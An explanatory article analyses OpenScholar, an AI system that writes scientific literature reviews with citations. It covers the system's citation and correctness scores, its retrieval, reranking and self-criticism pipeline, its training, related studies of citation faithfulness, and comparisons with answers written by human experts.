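PaperQA2's advantage over OpenScholar-8B on this set comes entirely from precision. Its short answers had about three citations each, and slightly more than half of those passed the check. OpenScholar-8B gave about seven times as many citations. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 9 of its citations per answer passed and 12 failed, compared with 1.7 and 1.5 for PaperQA2. A researcher looking for papers to read might well prefer OpenScholar-8B's longer list, while someone who wanted to rely on each citation without checking it would be better off with PaperQA2. The two systems' F1 scores are nearly equal because F1 measures proportions, not counts.

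Scores of around 50 were fairly normal at the time, though they look low. Yue and colleagues cite an earlier human evaluation of search engines that write answers, such as New Bing and Perplexity, in which the cited pages fully supported only 52% of statements. The OpenScholar team couldn't score Perplexity's citations, so that evaluation is also a rough guide to them, though it tested an earlier version of Perplexity.

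AttrScore can produce scores well above 50. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) used the same judge on the same biomedicine and neuroscience questions. GLM-5, an open-weight model with about 700 billion parameters, scored 67.0 and 68.5 when it answered from a plain keyword search of OpenScholar's datastore. With the project's own search tool, which uses the Europe PMC literature database, it scored 73.8 and 79.4. The same paper lists scores for OpenScholar-8B and PaperQA2 on these two sets, citing the *Nature* article for OpenScholar's. The scores match those in the preprint, so publication doesn't seem to have changed them.

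### Whether GPT-4o got a fair test

The team checked GPT-4o's citations of real papers against only the papers' abstracts, but checked OpenScholar's citations against the passages it had read before answering.

This favors OpenScholar in two ways. An abstract leaves out most of a paper, so GPT-4o could correctly cite a paper for a detail in its methods section and still fail. OpenScholar could also stay close to the wording of a passage that the judge would later see. Asai and colleagues report that the abstracts of most of the real papers GPT-4o cited didn't support the text, but they don't say how many of those papers supported it elsewhere.

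The use of abstracts may explain why GPT-4o's scores are so close to zero, but it can't explain why they are lower than OpenScholar's. About 21% of GPT-4o's references in computer science and 5% in biomedicine were real (see the previous section). Even if every real paper had fully supported its sentence, GPT-4o's precision would have been about 21 in computer science and 5 in biomedicine, assuming that it cited real and invented references equally often and that the invented ones counted as failures. With a perfect recall of 100, which is hardly possible with so few real papers, its F1 would have been about 35 and 10. OpenScholar-8B's F1 was 47.9 in computer science and 50.8 in biomedicine.

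An experiment by Gao and colleagues gives some idea of how a memory-only model would do if someone else found its sources. They had ChatGPT answer factual questions from memory, then searched for passages on each question and attached the best match to every sentence. Citation recall was 26.7, compared with 73.6 when ChatGPT read five passages before it answered. On questions from a Reddit forum, the figures were 15.5 and 51.1. The questions and the model differ from OpenScholar's, but the gap was large even though every reference was real and the judge saw a full passage.

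Gao and colleagues looked at the failures and found that ChatGPT often wrote correct sentences from memory that didn't resemble any of the passages. A low citation score therefore suggests that a reader can't confirm the answer by following its references, but it is poor evidence that the answer is false.

### The separate score for correctness

High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. Gao and colleagues used the top search result as the answer, cited that result as the source, and got almost perfect citation scores. Such an answer might address only part of the question, so benchmarks of this kind also need to measure the answer's content.

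On SciFact, one of the older datasets in ScholarQABench, in which systems label biomedical claims true or false, GPT-4o without retrieving papers was slightly more accurate than OpenScholar-8B (77.8% to 76.0%), but its citation F1 was 0.0, compared with 43.6 for OpenScholar-8B. On the yes-or-no questions in PubMedQA, another of the older datasets, OpenScholar-8B also led in accuracy, with 76.4% to GPT-4o's 65.8%.

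For the long answers in computer science, the experts' lists of key points count for 60% of the correctness score and the general criteria for 40%. Asai and colleagues had the OpenAI grader score from 0 to 1 how fully an answer covered each key point. Points the experts called essential counted twice as much as optional ones.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
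| OpenScholar-70B | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o (memory only) | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | Not scored |

Nature Asia's press release gives OpenScholar's leads over GPT-4o and PaperQA2 as 6.1% and 5.5%. These are differences in points, equivalent to relative improvements of about 14% and 12%.

OpenScholar-8B's 6.1-point lead over GPT-4o is small enough that the grading rules could have produced it. The preprint doesn't give separate weights for length, expertise, citations and excerpts. If they count equally, citations and excerpts together are worth 20 points out of 100. GPT-4o had no passages to quote from, so it could easily have lost 6 of those points while covering the key points just as well. On the other hand, the grader was an OpenAI model and may have favored the style of OpenAI's other models. Without the scores for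 the key points alone, nobody can tell how much better OpenScholar-8B's content was.

Those lists also depend somewhat on who writes them. For ten questions, Asai and colleagues had two experts write separate lists, then graded the same answers from four AI services against each list. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.79. The correlation fell to about 0.60 when the team left out the general criteria, which were the same for both experts. Some experts also asked for background that a direct answer might not need, and the team found that language models are good at supplying it.

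The citation part of the score depends more on whether an answer has citations than on whether they are right. OpenScholar-GPT-4o has the highest correctness in the table, even though its citation F1 is the lowest among the systems that searched and had their citations scored. PaperQA2 has the highest citation F1 but is only 0.6 points above GPT-4o for correctness. Its short answers probably covered fewer of the key points, and length is also one of the general criteria.

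Perplexity Pro came last although it searches the web, possibly because its saved answers lacked citation details that the grading rewards.

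## How OpenScholar finds, ranks and checks its sources

On the computer science questions, GPT-4o's citation F1 was 0.1 when it answered from memory. The score rose to 31.1 when the team gave the model ten passages from OpenScholar's datastore, and to 39.5 when it used the full OpenScholar pipeline. Most of GPT-4o's improvement therefore came from having passages to cite. Llama 3.1 8B gained more than GPT-4o did from the rest of the system. Its score rose from 0.0 to 26.1 with ten passages, and to 47.9 with the full pipeline and extra training.

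Asai and colleagues also removed parts of the pipeline one at a time and reran the same 100 questions.

| Version | Citation F1, OpenScholar-8B | Citation F1, OpenScholar-GPT-4o | Correctness, OpenScholar-8B | Correctness, OpenScholar-GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 47.9 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 57.7 |
| Without reranking | 28.2 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 52.4 |
| Without self-criticism | 50.2 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 55.1 |
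| Without citation checking | 44.0 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 55.6 |
| Without extra training | 42.3 | Does not apply | 49.4 | Does not apply |

The preprint gives no margins of error for these scores, and the models ran with a setting that makes their wording vary between runs. OpenScholar-8B's correctness score is 51.3 here and 51.1 in the main results, which suggests the last digit means little. Differences of two to four points could easily be due to chance, but the fall of nearly 20 points without reranking is very unlikely to be.

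### Searching three sources

Asai and colleagues illustrate the pipeline with a question about recent advances in using photonic crystals to enhance fluorescence for biosensing. These crystals have a repeating structure that controls how light moves through them, and they can make the glowing labels in a biological test easier to detect.

OpenScholar first searches its datastore for relevant passages. A small model called the retriever has already turned every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. The retriever turns the photonic crystal question into a vector too, and the program returns the 100 passages whose vectors are closest to it. A passage can match even if it uses different words from the question.

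The team computed the passage vectors in advance, which makes it practical to search more than 230 million passages. The retriever has 110 million parameters, far fewer than the models that write the answers. General-purpose retrievers often do badly on specialized text, so the team further trained an existing one, Contriever, on a mixture that included research papers.

The other two searches run over the internet. Semantic Scholar's search engine doesn't handle long questions well, so the writing model first turns the question into keywords. For each keyword search, OpenScholar takes the abstracts of the ten most-cited papers in the results. It also sends the original question to You.com, a web search service, and restricts the results to academic sites such as PubMed. For each of the ten web results, OpenScholar adds the full text to the pool if it is open access, and only the abstract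 if it isn't.

Asai and colleagues didn't test OpenScholar with just one of the three searches removed, so the preprint doesn't show how much each contributes. Plain retrieval used only the datastore, so any difference between its results and OpenScholar's could come partly from the other two searches.

### Ranking the passages

The three searches can produce from just over 100 to about a thousand passages, and the writing model gets ten of them. The reranker selects these ten by scoring each passage for relevance, taking the question and passage together as input. In the photonic crystal illustration, three passages get scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

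The retriever summarizes each passage in numbers before anyone asks a question. The reranker compares the passage with the question directly, so it is more likely to detect that a passage covers photonic crystals and biosensing but not fluorescence. This takes much more computing, which is practical for a thousand passages but not for 230 million.

The OpenScholar team trained the reranker to imitate Llama 3 70B's judgments of relevance, without using human ratings. Llama wrote questions based on paper abstracts, and the team retrieved ten passages for each question. Llama then scored each passage from 1 to 5. The team used passages that scored 4 or 5 as good examples and those that scored 1 or 2 as bad ones, and discarded the 3s.

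OpenScholar takes no more than three passages from any one paper, so ten passages have to come from at least four papers. It also adds a weighted citation count to the relevance score, which favors established papers over new ones, as the Semantic Scholar search already does. The preprint doesn't give the weight or any results without it.

Removing the reranker hurt performance more than removing any other component. Citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 28.2 for OpenScholar-8B and from 39.5 to 22.9 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o, a loss of about two-fifths for each. Correctness fell much less, by 1.7 and 5.3 points respectively, probably because a model given weak passages can still cover many of the expected points from memory but has little to cite for them.

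Without the reranker, GPT-4o scored 22.9, lower than the 31.1 it got from plain retrieval, though it still had self-criticism and citation checking. Those steps evidently can't make up for badly chosen passages. GPT-4o may also have received a different ten passages in the two tests. According to the notes to OpenScholar's code, copied by Ecosyste.ms, the program takes the first ten passages in its input file when there is no reranker. The preprint doesn't give the order of that file, or whether the three-passage limit and the citation weight were still on. Some of the drop may therefore come from how the team ran the test.

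### Drafting and self-criticism

In plain retrieval, the model writes its answer once. The preprint expresses this as

$$y, C = G(x, R(x, D))$$

where *x* is the question, *D* the datastore, *R* the retriever, *G* the writing model, *y* the answer and *C* its citations. OpenScholar treats that answer as a first draft, *y*₀. The model then writes up to three comments on the draft, each one sentence long, and revises the draft once for each comment:

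$$y_k = G(x,\, y_{k-1},\, f_k,\, P_k)$$

Here *f*ₖ is the comment and *P*ₖ is all the passages found so far. When the model comments that content is missing, it also writes a new search query, and OpenScholar searches again and adds the results to *P*ₖ. In the photonic crystal illustration, one comment is a request for more empirical findings on surface effects, and the revised answer presents the surface effect as a key development.

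The model writes all its comments about the first draft. Asai and colleagues chose not to have it write new ones after every revision because that would take longer and the original comments usually dealt with different problems.

Self-criticism helped GPT-4o but apparently not the small model, OpenScholar-8B. Without it, citation F1 fell from 39.5 to 31.0 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o and rose from 47.9 to 50.2 for OpenScholar-8B. Asai and colleagues conclude that more powerful models benefit more from criticizing their own work.

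Another possible explanation is that the 8B model's first drafts left little for the comments to fix. The team trained it on answers that had already been through self-criticism, with the stated aim of getting better answers without that step. Revision can also make an answer worse. When the team had a model compare first and final drafts for the training data, it chose the first draft about 20% of the time because the final one was over-edited or repetitive.

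The 2.3-point rise is too small to show that self-criticism harms OpenScholar-8B. But someone running the 8B model could probably skip the step to save time and lose very little, since correctness was only 0.2 points lower without it.

### Checking the citations

Finally, the writing model checks that the retrieved passages support each claim in its answer that needs a source. If a claim has no citation, the model searches for a passage that supports it and adds the citation number. This can fix a sentence that was based on a passage but didn't cite it. The check doesn't remove every uncited sentence, which is why the nanoparticle answer described earlier still has some.

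Without this step, OpenScholar-8B's citation F1 fell by 3.9 points to 44.0, and OpenScholar-GPT-4o's fell by 8.9 points to 30.6. The second drop may be larger because GPT-4o left more claims uncited in its drafts, but the preprint doesn't report how many citations the step added for either model.

The scoring almost guarantees some gain, because adding a citation to an uncited sentence can't lower recall. A bad citation would lower precision, but the preprint doesn't report precision and recall separately for these tests. The model that wrote the answer also does the check, so if it misread a passage the first time, it may well misread it again.

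### Training the 8B model

Good examples of literature reviews with accurate citations are scarce, so the team used the pipeline to make its own. The team started with a million paper abstracts and randomly chose 10,000 papers published after 2017. Llama 3.1 70B wrote questions based on their abstracts and answered them using the OpenScholar pipeline.

The same 70B model compared the first and final drafts of each answer and kept the better one. It then gave that answer two scores out of five, one for organization and one for factual precision and citation accuracy. The team discarded any answer that scored below 4.5 on either.

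The team made three kinds of training example from the remaining answers: writing an answer to a question, commenting on a draft, and revising a draft in response to a comment. It added synthetic fact-checking and yes-or-no questions, and existing scientific and general-purpose training data, so that half the total was scientific. The preprint gives the total as 130,135 examples. The code notes give 13,000, probably because a zero is missing.

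Without this training, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3 in the full pipeline, 5.6 points below OpenScholar-8B. That makes it possible to split up the small model's improvement on the computer science questions:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Citation F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.0 | |
| Plain retrieval | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Full pipeline, original model | 42.3 | 16.2 |
| Full pipeline, trained model | 47.9 | 5.6 |

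The training was the hardest part of OpenScholar-8B to develop, but it added the least at this stage. Even the original Llama model had a slightly higher citation F1 in the pipeline than GPT-4o did. The sizes of these gains depend on the order in which the parts were added, though, so the training might have added more or less to plain retrieval.

### Plain retrieval against the full pipeline

The full pipeline's advantage varied a lot between models and subjects. Each cell below gives citation F1 with plain retrieval, then with the full pipeline.

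| Model | Computer science | Mixed | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (trained for the full pipeline) | 26.1 → 47.9 | 25.3 → 42.8 | 38.0 → 50.8 | 36.8 → 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.5 → 45.9 | 41.4 → 54.7 | 53.8 → 55.9 | 58.1 → 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31.1 → 39.5 | 31.5 → 37.5 | 36.3 → 51.5 | 21.9 → 43.5 |

The full pipeline did better than plain retrieval in all twelve comparisons, so it very probably helps. It added 6.0 points for GPT-4o on the mixed set and 21.6 on neuroscience. For Llama 3.1 70B, it added 21.4 points on computer science but only 2.1 on biomedicine. Even with plain retrieval, the 70B model had a higher citation F1 in biomedicine and neuroscience than OpenScholar-8B had with the full pipeline.

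On the three older datasets, where one paper can answer each question, the pipeline added between 0.6 and 9.1 points. Plain retrieval may be enough for many of those questions because the model only has to find and keep track of one paper.

The headline comparison leaves out GPT-4o with plain retrieval, which gives the model ten passages to read. On the computer science questions, this version scored 52.4 for correctness, slightly above OpenScholar-8B's 51.1. Retrieval therefore eliminates OpenScholar-8B's lead over GPT-4o in correctness and reduces its lead in citation F1 from about 48 points to 17, which is still substantial.

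The full pipeline costs more to run than plain retrieval. Asai and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o cost about 1 cent per computer science question with plain retrieval and 5 cents with the full pipeline. The 8B model's cost rose from a hundredth of a cent to about a third of a cent, so OpenScholar-8B was still cheaper than GPT-4o with either method. PaperQA2, which had about the same citation F1 as OpenScholar-8B on these questions, cost between 30 cents and $2.30 per question.

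### Supplying more passages

Giving the model more than ten passages might help make up for imperfect ranking. The extra passages would fit, since Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000 tokens and 25 passages contain only about 6,250 words.

The original 8B model's correctness improved when the team raised the number of passages from five to ten, but further increases lowered both its correctness and its citation F1, which fell to about 10. The trained 8B model still did well with up to 20 passages. Its citation F1 and that of the original 70B model declined somewhat but stayed around 40.

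Asai and colleagues credit the training with helping the small model use more text. If so, training helps much more than the 5.6-point gain with ten passages suggests. But they don't make clear whether the original and trained models both used the full pipeline in this experiment, so the pipeline may account for some of the gap. Even the better models didn't cite more accurately with more passages, which makes the reranker's choice of the first ten more important.

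### The datastore behind the scores

The preprint's scores come from the older datastore, version 2 of peS2o, which is a collection of papers that Ai2 prepared for training language models. The team used it because the 45-million-paper version that Ai2 advertises wasn't ready when they built their models and benchmark.

According to Soldaini and Lo (2023) in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset*, peS2o contains 38.97 million documents and has a cutoff date of 3 January 2023. About 8.3 million of the documents are full papers, and the other 30.7 million (79%) are just titles and abstracts. Because full papers are much longer, they supply about 86% of the words.

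So for most papers in the collection, OpenScholar could find a main result but not the details of a method or experiment. Soldaini and Lo removed figures, tables and reference lists from the full papers, so a number that appears only in a results table isn't in the datastore. The collection also leaves out non-English papers and papers from before 1970.

The datastore was 18 to 20 months out of date when the team collected the computer science and mixed sets. Unlike plain retrieval, the full pipeline could find newer papers through Semantic Scholar and the web. This may explain part of plain retrieval's lower scores, especially for correctness on questions about recent work.

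A newer datastore might therefore improve OpenScholar's answers. Asai and colleagues ran the computer science questions through the October 2024 version and found that the top 20 results included many papers from 2023 and 2024, even though they had trained the retriever on the older collection. They report the papers' publication years but no scores for answers based on them. Both datastores are public, so other researchers could compare the answers each one produces.

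### How a real passage can mislead

A model can misread its source text even when that text is real. Asai and colleagues consider this a particular weakness of the 8B model, which follows instructions less reliably and has less scientific knowledge.

A 250-word passage also leaves out a lot of context. It may report a result without the limitation that appears on the next page, or describe someone else's method so that it looks like the paper's own. The attached title helps identify the paper but doesn't supply the missing context.

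In the answer about cooling levitated nanoparticles, one citation may mislead readers even if it passes the automatic check. OpenScholar-GPT-4o wrote that a technique called cold damping uses external electrodes to apply electrostatic forces, and cited two papers. The expert who answered the same question cited one of those papers for a different version of cold damping, which works by moving the optical trap that holds the particle. The paper may describe the electrode method as earlier work. If OpenScholar retrieved that passage, the citation would pass the check, but a reader could still wrongly think the electrode method was the paper's own.

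### Whether the model used the source it cites

A cited source can also support a sentence without having influenced what the model wrote. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call such a citation correct but not faithful.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and a retrieved passage contains the answer, Berlin. The model might take the answer from the passage, or it might produce the answer from its training and cite the passage because it matches. The sentence and citation look identical either way. Citation F1 measures only whether the cited passage supports the sentence, so both answers get a perfect score.

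Researchers, too, often look up a source for something they already know, and a reader can check a correct citation however the author found it. Whether a model based its claim on the source it cites matters more when the evidence is mixed. A model that learned an outdated medical claim in training could repeat it and cite the one passage that agrees, even if four others contradict it. The reader would find real support for the claim and might assume that the answer took the other passages into account. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about fields such as medicine and law, where judging the sources takes expertise.

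Some researchers describe citations added after an answer is complete as "unfaithful to the model by design," because the search for a source can't have influenced the text. OpenScholar adds some citations this way during its citation check. But the passages are usually in the model's input before it writes the sentence, so an added citation may well point to something the model used, though nobody can tell from the finished answer whether it does.

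Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model designed to answer from retrieved text, for unfaithful citations. They gave it questions with five Wikipedia passages each, took a short phrase from each answer and added it to a passage that the model hadn't cited for that phrase. Then they asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage for the phrase, it was probably choosing the citation by matching words rather than by where its answer came from.

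Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated document, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the answers in which the original phrase appeared again, about two-thirds of the total. They measure how often a planted phrase misled the model, which may be much higher than its rate of unfaithful citations in normal use.

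Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that the original lacked. They measured

$$\text{Effect} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{phrase added}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no phrase added})$$

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model about the size of OpenScholar-8B. In one case, it correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still there.

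For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the effect was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan sum up the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. Pooling the three sets gives 12.9%, which is closer to one in eight.

The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Without the added phrase, the model cited 100% of them, because the researchers had picked passages it was already citing. With the phrase, it cited 79–90% of them again, which would have looked like very strong evidence of word matching without the control. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, the effect was 11–20%.

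These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the two experiments used different models, citation formats and rules for counting. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite a passage they had added the words to, since it then contained those words. They hadn't checked individual cases by hand to see how often this applied.

They also tested three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search for information, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. None of the three cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The test could probably have detected a change of about seven points. Unlike these models, OpenScholar-8B was trained using a filter that included citation accuracy. But the judge rated finished answers, which don't reveal what passages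 the model relied on.

The most direct evidence about OpenScholar-8B comes from a study of Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined what determines whether Llama 3.1 8B adds a citation. They asked it simple factual questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other to see which parts changed whether it cited the document.

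One example paired the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" with a question about Uganda's capital. The question was the same in both runs, but copying the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question between runs was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model seems to mark a name in the question when the same name appears in the document, and this mark helps trigger the citation later. The representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

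This suggests that the model can cite a document partly because the names match, whether or not it took the answer from there. In OpenScholar, nearly every passage that survives reranking shares important terms with the question, so matching names would be a poor guide to which of the ten passages to cite. When van Dort and Heuss gave the model questions that required several documents, it cited exactly the right ones only 0.1% of the time. Strengthening the parts they had identified raised this to 2.4%. Both figures are probably too low, because the scoring missed citations in an unexpected format, such as "from Document 1".

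The detailed analysis tested Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta released it, on short questions with one-fact answers, which are much simpler than a literature review. OpenScholar's training included thousands of long answers with citations, which may have changed how the model chooses citations.

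## Comparison with answers written by human experts

According to the University of Washington, OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts. The comparison used the 108 questions in the mixed set, which twelve PhD students and postdocs from American research institutions answered without AI tools. They could use search engines such as Google Scholar. They timed themselves and took about 56 minutes per answer on average, and over an hour for physics answers.

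Asai and colleagues asked the experts to add a citation to every sentence that needed one and to copy the paragraph of the paper that supported their answer. The automatic judge could then compare each sentence with the copied text, much as it compared OpenScholar's sentences with retrieved passages. The experts' answers represent what a specialist can write in about an hour, which is well short of a published review article.

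### The experts' citation scores

The table gives the preprint's citation precision and recall on the 108 questions. The experts' F1 is calculated from the other two columns.

| Who wrote the answers | Precision | Recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 44.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 42.5 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 53.1 | 42.2 | 47.2 |
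| GPT-4o (memory only) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

OpenScholar-8B cites papers almost exactly as accurately as the experts do. The experts gave about 650 citations in total, so chance alone could move their precision by roughly four points in either direction, which is more than the differences between them and the 8B model.

The claim that OpenScholar cites like an expert fits OpenScholar-GPT-4o less well, since it scored 6.4 points below the experts on precision and 4.4 points below them on recall. Asai and colleagues describe this as slightly worse. PaperQA2 matched the experts on recall and beat them on precision by 8.7 points. If these scores are enough to conclude that OpenScholar-8B cites like an expert, the same conclusion applies to PaperQA2.

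The experts' answers were also much shorter than OpenScholar-8B's, averaging 290 words and six citations. About 2.7 of those six citations passed the check and 3.3 failed, compared with about 9 and 12 for OpenScholar-8B. OpenScholar-8B therefore gave more than three times as many citations that passed, but also nearly four times as many that failed.

### Why careful experts scored in the forties

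Specialists who spent an hour finding six papers probably didn't get more than half of their citations wrong. Three of their answers, printed in full in the preprint, suggest other reasons for their low scores.

The expert's answer to a question about simulating pairs of black holes has twelve sentences, and only five have citations. Most of the others give textbook background, for example that the black holes spiral inward as they lose energy. If the scorer counted all twelve sentences, recall couldn't exceed 42% even with five perfect citations. Another answer, about drug-carrying lipid nanoparticles that tend to collect in the liver, has citations in four of its eleven sentences, for a maximum of 36%. But the third answer, on detecting tumors with semiconducting polymers, has a citation in every sentence, so the experts didn't all leave background uncited.

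A correct judge would have to reject some of the experts' citations because the text they copied doesn't support the claim. The lipid nanoparticle answer says that particles made of both lipids and polymers might reduce accumulation in the liver, but the paragraph the expert copied is about treating a tumor in the eye and doesn't mention the liver. In the black hole answer, a sentence about when a certain approximation is valid cites a paragraph that describes a gravitational wave signal and says nothing about the approximation. Both papers may support the claims elsewhere.

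This problem may affect the experts more than OpenScholar. An expert can write a sentence based on a whole paper and years of background knowledge, then copy one paragraph that covers only part of that sentence. OpenScholar works from little more than the passages it cites, so its sentences are likely to stay closer to them. Li and colleagues examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made while judging citations and attributed about 27% of them to a similar mismatch, in which the human annotators had seen more text than the model was given, such as the whole web page instead of an extract.

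The judge adds more error. Yue and colleagues, who built AttrScore, list overlooking context and ignoring numbers among the main reasons automatic judges fail. People also disagree sometimes. When two members of Buchmann's team labeled the same answers about research papers, their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Random mistakes by a judge also make different authors look more alike. Suppose that AttrScore is right 76% of the time, as it was in Buchmann and colleagues' test, and is equally likely to misjudge good and bad citations. It would then accept 76% of good citations and 24% of bad ones, and a real gap of 10 points between two authors would shrink to about 5. The experts could therefore be several points more or less precise than OpenScholar-8B, and we could not tell from the scores.

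So OpenScholar-8B does match the experts on this measure, as claimed. The scores don't show that most of its citations are right, or that most of the experts' citations are wrong. People would have to read the cited papers to find out.

### Which answers scientists preferred

Asai and colleagues also had 16 scientists compare the experts' answers with those of three systems. Twelve had written some of the answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. The evaluators saw each question with one human answer and one model answer, in random order and without names. They rated both, then chose the better one or declared a tie.

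| System | Beat the expert | Tied | Lost to the expert | Answers rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 80.0% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o (memory only) | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 69.7% |

OpenScholar-8B's answers were more helpful than the experts' 51% of the time, and OpenScholar-GPT-4o's were more helpful 70% of the time. Nature Asia combines these results into a range of around 50% to 70% for OpenScholar. Times Higher Education attributes the 70% to ScholarQABench because it mistook the benchmark for a second version of OpenScholar.

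The two best-known results about experts come from different systems. OpenScholar-8B matched the experts' citation scores and won about half of its comparisons with their answers. OpenScholar-GPT-4o won 70% of its comparisons but had lower citation scores than the experts.

The evaluators liked both versions of OpenScholar mainly for their broader coverage. On a five-point scale, they rated OpenScholar-8B 0.7 points above the experts on coverage, but 0.3 points below them on organization and 0.4 on relevance to the question. OpenScholar-GPT-4o scored higher than the experts on coverage and organization and equaled them on relevance.

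Ratings of the human answers depended heavily on which system's answers they were compared with. If the differences printed in the preprint are percentage points, evaluators found about 84% of the experts' answers useful in the comparison with GPT-4o, but only about 58% in the comparison with OpenScholar-GPT-4o. The experts' answers may have seemed less adequate in the second comparison because OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers were more than twice as long, while GPT-4o's were also short.

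### The effect of length

On average, OpenScholar-8B's answers were 2.0 times as long as the experts', and OpenScholar-GPT-4o's were about 2.4 times as long. To check whether evaluators simply preferred longer answers, the team had GPT-4o summarize OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers to 50 randomly chosen questions in under 300 words. The summaries averaged 333 words, compared with 290 for the experts' answers.

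OpenScholar-GPT-4o's shortened answers won or tied in 75% of comparisons and its full-length answers in 76.8%, so length doesn't seem to explain most of its advantage. But with 50 questions, the 75% could easily be off by ten points. The preprint also doesn't separate wins from ties in that figure, so if there were many more ties, the shortened answers could have won much less often than 70% of the time.

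The team didn't repeat the control with OpenScholar-8B, which had a much smaller lead over the experts and poorer organization. Length could account for more of its 50.8% win rate. The preprint also has no citation scores for the shortened answers, so it doesn't show whether their citations still matched the text.

The answers may have been even longer in the *Nature* version than in the preprint. The Times Higher Education article reports averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the two OpenScholar systems and 424 for the experts, compared with 716, 579 and 290 in the preprint. It doesn't explain the difference, but the win rates stayed the same, so the team may just have counted words differently.

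### Why the preferences are weak evidence about citations

GPT-4o's results are the clearest sign that the evaluators weren't checking citations. Its citation precision on these questions was 0.8, and it invented most of its references in the two fields where the team counted them. Yet evaluators preferred its answers to the experts' in almost a third of comparisons and rated 69.7% of its answers useful. An answer counted as useful if it scored at least 4 out of 5, and the instructions describe a 4 as giving "a great set of papers highly related to my question". Evaluators are unlikely to have given such high scores so often if they had tried to find the papers GPT-4o cited.

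The evaluators had little time to check citations. Asai and colleagues report that each comparison took five minutes on average. An expert's answer and one from OpenScholar-8B together had about 28 citations, so an evaluator would have had around 11 seconds per citation even without reading the answers. The team acknowledges that evaluators may have focused on the overall quality of the writing instead of carefully checking facts or citations.

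Evaluators could also explain their choices. The team read a random sample of 59 explanations and noted which of four subjects each mentioned. Coverage appeared in 29%, relevance in 23%, organization in 12% and citations in 9%, or about five explanations. The citations category included comments on the choice of papers, so even those five may not be about citation accuracy.

Some evaluators' explanations suggest that they read the answers quickly. For a question requesting papers on generating synthetic data, especially hard reasoning problems, one evaluator preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer because the expert had discussed only "2-3 papers". The expert had cited six, though perhaps only half of them were about reasoning. The third and fifth entries in OpenScholar-8B's numbered list are the same paper, so the list looks longer than it is.

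Another question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. The evaluator preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer because it listed several kinds that could. One of the answer's examples is a capsule that helps cells survive "after transplantation into the brain". Transplantation would bypass the barrier, so the cited study is poor evidence that capsules can cross it from the blood. Someone comparing two answers for five minutes could easily miss this.

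### Whether the cited papers were the right ones

An answer can have well-supported sentences and still cite the wrong papers for a reader who wants to learn the field. For example, in answering the question about cooling levitated nanoparticles, the expert described three methods and cited experiments for each, including one from 2011 that used feedback to cool a particle from room temperature to 1.5 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. OpenScholar-GPT-4o described at least four methods, in more detail.

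The evaluator preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer to the expert's, scoring it higher for coverage (5 against 4) but lower for relevance (4 against 5), and wrote that its citations were "not well chosen". The answer cited theoretical papers to introduce experimental techniques, and some of its papers weren't the most representative in the field. For instance, it supported a description of feedback cooling partly with a paper on the theory of cavity cooling, which is a different method.

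Another physics question asked for recent experiments on the Casimir force, a tiny force between surfaces that are extremely close together. The expert cited experiments from 2017, 2019 and 2021. In the printed part of OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer, the papers with dates are from 2006, 2009 and 2012. The evaluator preferred the expert's answer, acknowledging that OpenScholar-GPT-4o's had more experiments and more detail but finding its experiments too outdated for a question about recent work.

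Missing newer research didn't always matter to evaluators. For a computer science question about the "latest works" on adapting a type of language model to search, the expert covered newer research than OpenScholar-8B did. The evaluator still slightly preferred OpenScholar-8B for its wider coverage, reasoning that the question seemed to come from a novice.

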